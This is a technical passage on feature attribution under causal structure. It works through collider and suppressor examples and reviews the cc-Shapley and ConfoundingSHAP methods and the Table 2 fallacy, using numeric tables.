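M is a collider as well as a mediator, because X and C both affect it. We can isolate the effect of the collider by removing the arrow from C to X and keeping the variance of X at 1. Nothing then confounds X, and a simple regression of income on X gives its correct total effect of 2. But a network trained on X and M gives X a weight of −0.48. Among people with the same job level, those with more education tend to have lower status, so education serves as a proxy for low status in the network. As a result, education has a negative attribution for anyone with above-average education, even though it raises income both directly and through job level.

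A feature can receive credit when it is unrelated to the outcome. Let X₁ = Y + X₂, where X₂ is unrelated to Y. For example, Y could be a person's weight, X₂ the weight of their clothes and X₁ the reading on a scale, each measured from its average. Then X₁ − X₂ predicts Y exactly. Statisticians call X₂ a suppressor, because it removes noise from another variable. If Y and X₂ have equal variance, adding X₂ to the regression raises the coefficient of X₁ from 0.5 to 1.

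The weight of −1 on X₂ correctly describes the network, whose output falls by 1 when X₂ alone rises by 1. But if a person puts on heavier clothes, X₂ and the scale reading rise by the same amount, so the output doesn't change. The direct effect of X₂ on the output is −1, its mediated effect is +1 and its total effect is 0. The negative weight therefore doesn't mean that people in heavy clothes weigh less.

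The data alone don't show which kind of adjustment was made. *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither* discusses an example from Simpson in which half of the patients die whether or not they are treated, and an association appears once the regression includes sex. Sex is a common cause, so the adjusted association is the one to trust. In both examples, a feature unrelated to the outcome gains a nonzero coefficient when another variable enters the regression.

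### How cc-Shapley changes the Shapley value

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, propose scores that are free of collider bias. They want to know how informative a feature is about the real outcome Y, so they begin with conditional Shapley values for Y instead of for a network's output. The features that have already entered form the context. In an ordinary conditional Shapley value, we observe both the context and the feature being scored. In cc-Shapley, short for causal context Shapley, we observe the scored feature but set the context S by hand:

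contribution of feature j in context S = E[ Y | xⱼ, do(S) ] − E[ Y | do(S) ]

The usual Shapley weights then average this over all contexts. Setting a collider by intervention removes the arrows into it, so it no longer creates an association between its causes.

Suppose Y and X₂ are normally distributed with variance 1, and a person has Y = 1 and X₂ = 2, so that X₁ = 3.

| Method | X₁ (scale reading) | X₂ (clothes) | Sum |
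|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal Shapley | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Causal Shapley | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Conditional Shapley | 1.25 | −0.25 | 1 |
| Asymmetric Shapley | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| do-Shapley, for Y itself | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cc-Shapley | 1.25 | 0 | 1.25 |

The do-Shapley values are zero because neither the scale nor the clothes affect a person's weight. With cc-Shapley, the clothes get a score of zero, and the scale reading's score still includes the benefit of knowing about the clothes. However, the scores no longer have to add up to the prediction. Martin and Haufe call the negative causal Shapley value of a suppressor false, which is fair if we read the value as a statement about Y, but it is defensible as a statement about the network, since the network does subtract X₂.

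Asymmetric values also look good in this table, but Martin and Haufe object to them using a different graph, in which Y affects M and M affects X. In that graph, X is informative about Y on its own, but the method always adds X after M and gives it zero credit. If X affected M and M affected Y, the same method would give X credit.

The paper's main example is a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test. Blood glucose is 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise with a standard deviation of 10, and 15% of patients have diabetes. A glucose reading of 125 by itself implies a 7% chance of diabetes. The chance rises to 96% if the patient ate only 20 units of carbohydrate and falls to 3% if they ate the average of 60. Because a large breakfast can explain a high reading, conditional Shapley values make carbohydrates look protective against diabetes, whereas the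 cc-Shapley value of carbohydrates is zero.

### When observation can replace intervention

Most analysts can't set a patient's glucose by hand, so Martin and Haufe prove when recorded data are enough:

- If nothing in the context affects the target or the scored feature, the analyst can ignore the context. This is why glucose drops out when we score carbohydrates.
- If no open backdoor path runs from the context to the target or to the scored feature, observing the context gives the same answer as setting it.
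- The same is true if the target affects none of these features and shares no outside common cause with any of them.
- In some other cases, the analyst can adjust for a further set of features W. The context must not affect W or the scored feature, and W must block every backdoor path from the context to the target, both alone and together with the scored feature.

In the last case, the contribution is

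E over W given xⱼ of E[ Y | xⱼ, S, W ] − E over W of E[ Y | S, W ]

In the three-input example, scoring M in the context of X meets none of these conditions. X affects M, and C is a common cause of both. In this case, the analyst has to fit a structural causal model, simulate the intervention and train two prediction models on the simulated cases, one with the scored feature and one without. The program repeats this for every feature and every context, and Martin and Haufe acknowledge that the method doesn't scale in this form. They also assume a known graph with no hidden confounders.

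cc-Shapley does not remove ordinary confounding. For the person with C = 1, X = 2 and M = 3, whose expected income is 11, the cc-Shapley values are 4.27 for C, 5.51 for X and 8.40 for M, which add up to 18.2. The value for X is higher than its total effect of 4 because, when X enters first, its contribution is the full 10.72 that we would predict from seeing X = 2, including the association through backdoor paths. Martin and Haufe allow this deliberately, because symptoms don't cause a disease and would all score zero if only causal associations counted. A high cc-Shapley value therefore means that a feature is informative, but it doesn't mean that changing the feature would change the outcome.

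### The cc-Shapley experiments

The largest test used 3,000 random linear models with eight features and a target. Martin and Haufe compared the coefficient of one feature, X₁, when it was alone in the regression, when they also observed X₂, and when they set X₂ by hand. They learned each graph from the data with DirectLiNGAM, an algorithm for linear models with non-normal noise. When X₂ acted almost entirely as a collider, observing it usually moved the coefficient of X₁ far from its value in the regression on X₁ alone, while setting X₂ by hand left the coefficient unchanged. This confirms the theory and shows that an expert doesn't always have to supply the graph, although the simulated data met DirectLiNGAM's assumptions exactly.

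In a second simulation, the chance of diabetes rose with body mass index (BMI), from 12% at a BMI of 25 to 27% at 35. Conditional Shapley values still made a high BMI look protective. BMI and diabetes both raise blood sugar, so among people with the same blood sugar, those with a high BMI are less likely to have diabetes. The cc-Shapley value of BMI was positive and equal to its simple association with diabetes, because blood sugar affects neither.

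The only real data were the protein measurements that Reddy and colleagues also used, with the protein PKA as the target. The proteins P38 and PKC were each positively associated with PKA on their own, but high levels of P38 often had negative conditional Shapley values, and high levels of PKC had mixed or negative ones. The cc-Shapley values were closer to the simple associations. Martin and Haufe computed all the scores on cases simulated from a model fitted to the known graph, so the experiment shows how the two scores differ if the graph is right. The correct scores are unknown, and a score close to the simple association isn't necessarily correct, because confounding can distort that association too.

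An input's simple association with the target is not always enough, because some inputs are informative only in the context of others. Martin and Haufe illustrate this with a target that is the product of two independent inputs, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and they say that neither input is informative alone. But learning either input changes the expected product by 0.25. Their point does hold if each input is instead −1 or 1 with equal probability. It also holds in Simpson's example, where the treatment shows its effect only when sex is taken into account.

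### Dividing the bias among covariates

*ConfoundingSHAP* (Brockschmidt, Thies and colleagues, 2026) uses the Shapley formula to identify which of several recorded possible confounders matter. Its values explain the bias in an estimated treatment effect, so they don't measure how a network uses its inputs to reach a prediction.

For a set of covariates S, they define

bias(S) = observed contrast given S − causal contrast given S

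The observed contrast is the difference in average outcome between treated and untreated people who have the same values of the covariates in S. The causal contrast is the average treatment effect among the same people, estimated by adjusting for every recorded covariate. The bias is the observed contrast minus the causal contrast, and the value function is the negative of its average. A covariate's share is the amount of bias that adjusting for it removes, averaged over all orders in which the covariates can be added. The shares add up to the bias of the unadjusted comparison.

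The method is for yes-or-no treatments, but the same arithmetic works with slopes. Suppose the effect of M on income is 2, and we want to estimate it having recorded both C and X.

| Adjusted for | Slope of income on M | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.97 | 2.97 |
| C | 2.53 | 0.53 |
| X | 3.71 | 1.71 |
| C and X | 2 | 0 |

Adjusting for C removes 2.44 if C enters first and 1.71 if it enters second, so its share is 2.07. X's share is 0.90.

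Adjusting for a real confounder can also increase the bias. Brockschmidt and colleagues construct a case with two yes-or-no confounders and a treatment that has no effect. The two biases cancel in the unadjusted comparison, which correctly shows no difference. Adjusting for only the first confounder gives an average bias of 0.10, and adjusting for only the second gives 0.33. The two confounders' shares of the bias are +0.12 and −0.12, so the shares show the confounding even though the total is zero.

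A negative share doesn't always indicate a confounder. An instrumental variable affects only who gets treated, so it isn't a confounder, but adjusting for it while a confounder is missing can increase the remaining bias. If the treatment is the sum of an instrument, a confounder and noise, each with variance 1, and the outcome equals the confounder, adjusting for the instrument raises the bias from 0.33 to 0.50, and the instrument's share is −0.08.

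### How ConfoundingSHAP performed

Each set of covariates needs its own regressions. Brockschmidt and colleagues avoid training new models for each set by using TabPFN, a pretrained network that makes predictions for a new table of data without further training. With 11 covariates, evaluating all 2,048 sets still took 7.5 hours, while an approximation that used 128 of them took 27 minutes.

They first simulated data with known confounders alongside variables that affected only the outcome, variables that changed only the size of the treatment effect, and instruments. With four covariates, the single confounder had a large value and the rest were close to zero. With 17 covariates, the five true confounders ranked in the top five in all ten runs. Accuracy was lower with 200 covariates but improved as the program evaluated more sets.

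The most convincing test used records of 1,054 patients from two arms of an HIV drug trial. Treatment in the trial was random, so there should be no confounding, and the values were near zero. The researchers then replaced the treatment and outcome with simulated ones that depended on five of the 11 patient characteristics, and those five received the largest values.

In another benchmark, with real covariates and simulated outcomes, removing the top-ranked covariates increased the error in estimated individual treatment effects more than removing random or low-ranked ones. This result is weaker evidence about confounding, because losing a covariate that changes the size of the treatment effect would also increase that error.

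Finally, they studied 5,735 critically ill patients, some of whom had a catheter placed in the right side of the heart. By their estimate, an illness severity score was an important confounder of the catheter's effect on 30-day mortality, and the patient's ID number contributed almost no confounding. Both results are plausible, but nobody knows the true amount of confounding.

None of the simulations included a mediator or a collider among the covariates, and the method can't detect either. Brockschmidt and colleagues require covariates recorded before treatment, for good reason. If we study the effect of X and mistakenly list M as a covariate alongside C, the method estimates the causal effect as 1 instead of 2. It then calculates a bias of 4.36 instead of 3.36 and attributes more of it to M (2.32) than to C (2.04), even though M is not a confounder.

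Adjusting for a variable can introduce bias even if it was recorded before treatment. Suppose one hidden variable determines the treatment, another determines the outcome, and a covariate B, measured earlier, is the sum of the two. The treatment has no effect and the unadjusted slope is correctly 0, but adjusting for B changes it to −1. The method would then attribute a bias of +1 to B, even though the unadjusted estimate was correct. The error arises because the method assumes that the full set of covariates is sufficient, which is false here. The analyst can only justify that assumption from a causal graph.

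### The Table 2 fallacy

Medical papers often list regression coefficients in Table 2. Westreich and Greenland (2013), in *The Table 2 Fallacy*, warn against reading all these coefficients as the same kind of effect. In their example, researchers study whether HIV infection raises the risk of stroke and adjust for smoking and age. Age affects smoking, and both affect the risk of infection. If this causal graph is correct, the coefficient for HIV is a total effect. The coefficient for smoking leaves out its effect through HIV, and the one for age leaves out its effects through smoking and HIV.

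The arrows are the same as in the three-input example, with age as C, smoking as X and HIV as M. Westreich and Greenland add a hidden variable that affects only smoking and stroke. The last column below shows how an equivalent variable U affects a network trained to predict income from all three inputs. Here U has variance 1, X's existing noise includes 0.5U, and U is added to income.

| Input | Weight without U | What it measures | Weight with U hidden |
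|---|---|---|---|
| C | 3 | direct effect | 1.89 |
| X | 1 | direct effect | 2.39 |
| M | 2 | total effect | 2 |

The weight of M is still correct, because adjusting for X and C blocks every backdoor path from M through U. U confounds X, more than doubling its weight. U also biases the weight of C, even though the two are connected only through X. X is a collider of C and U, so holding X fixed makes them related. An attribution list for this network would include all three inputs without showing that only M's effect is unbiased.

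Researchers do read attribution lists this way. Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, found that business researchers increasingly use explanations of a model to draw conclusions about the data.

Arnold, Davies and colleagues (2020), in *Reflection on modern methods*, advise against ranking the contributions of predictors in most cases, because the size and even the sign of each contribution depend on which other predictors are in the model. They discuss a study of blood clots in cancer patients, in which an algorithm reduced 20 candidate predictors to two, tumour site and D-dimer level. D-dimer is a protein that appears in the blood only after clotting has begun, so it predicts clots very well but does not cause them. To estimate how much chemotherapy raises the risk of clots, they would adjust for age, sex, tumour site and tumour size,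 and leave out platelet count, which is a mediator in their graph.

Their advice against ranking is too strong for an engineer who only wants to know which inputs a network relies on. But to estimate effects in the world, each feature generally needs its own model, as Arnold and colleagues and Westreich and Greenland agree. In the three-input example, the model for the total effect of X must include C and leave out M, while the model for the effect of M must include both C and X.
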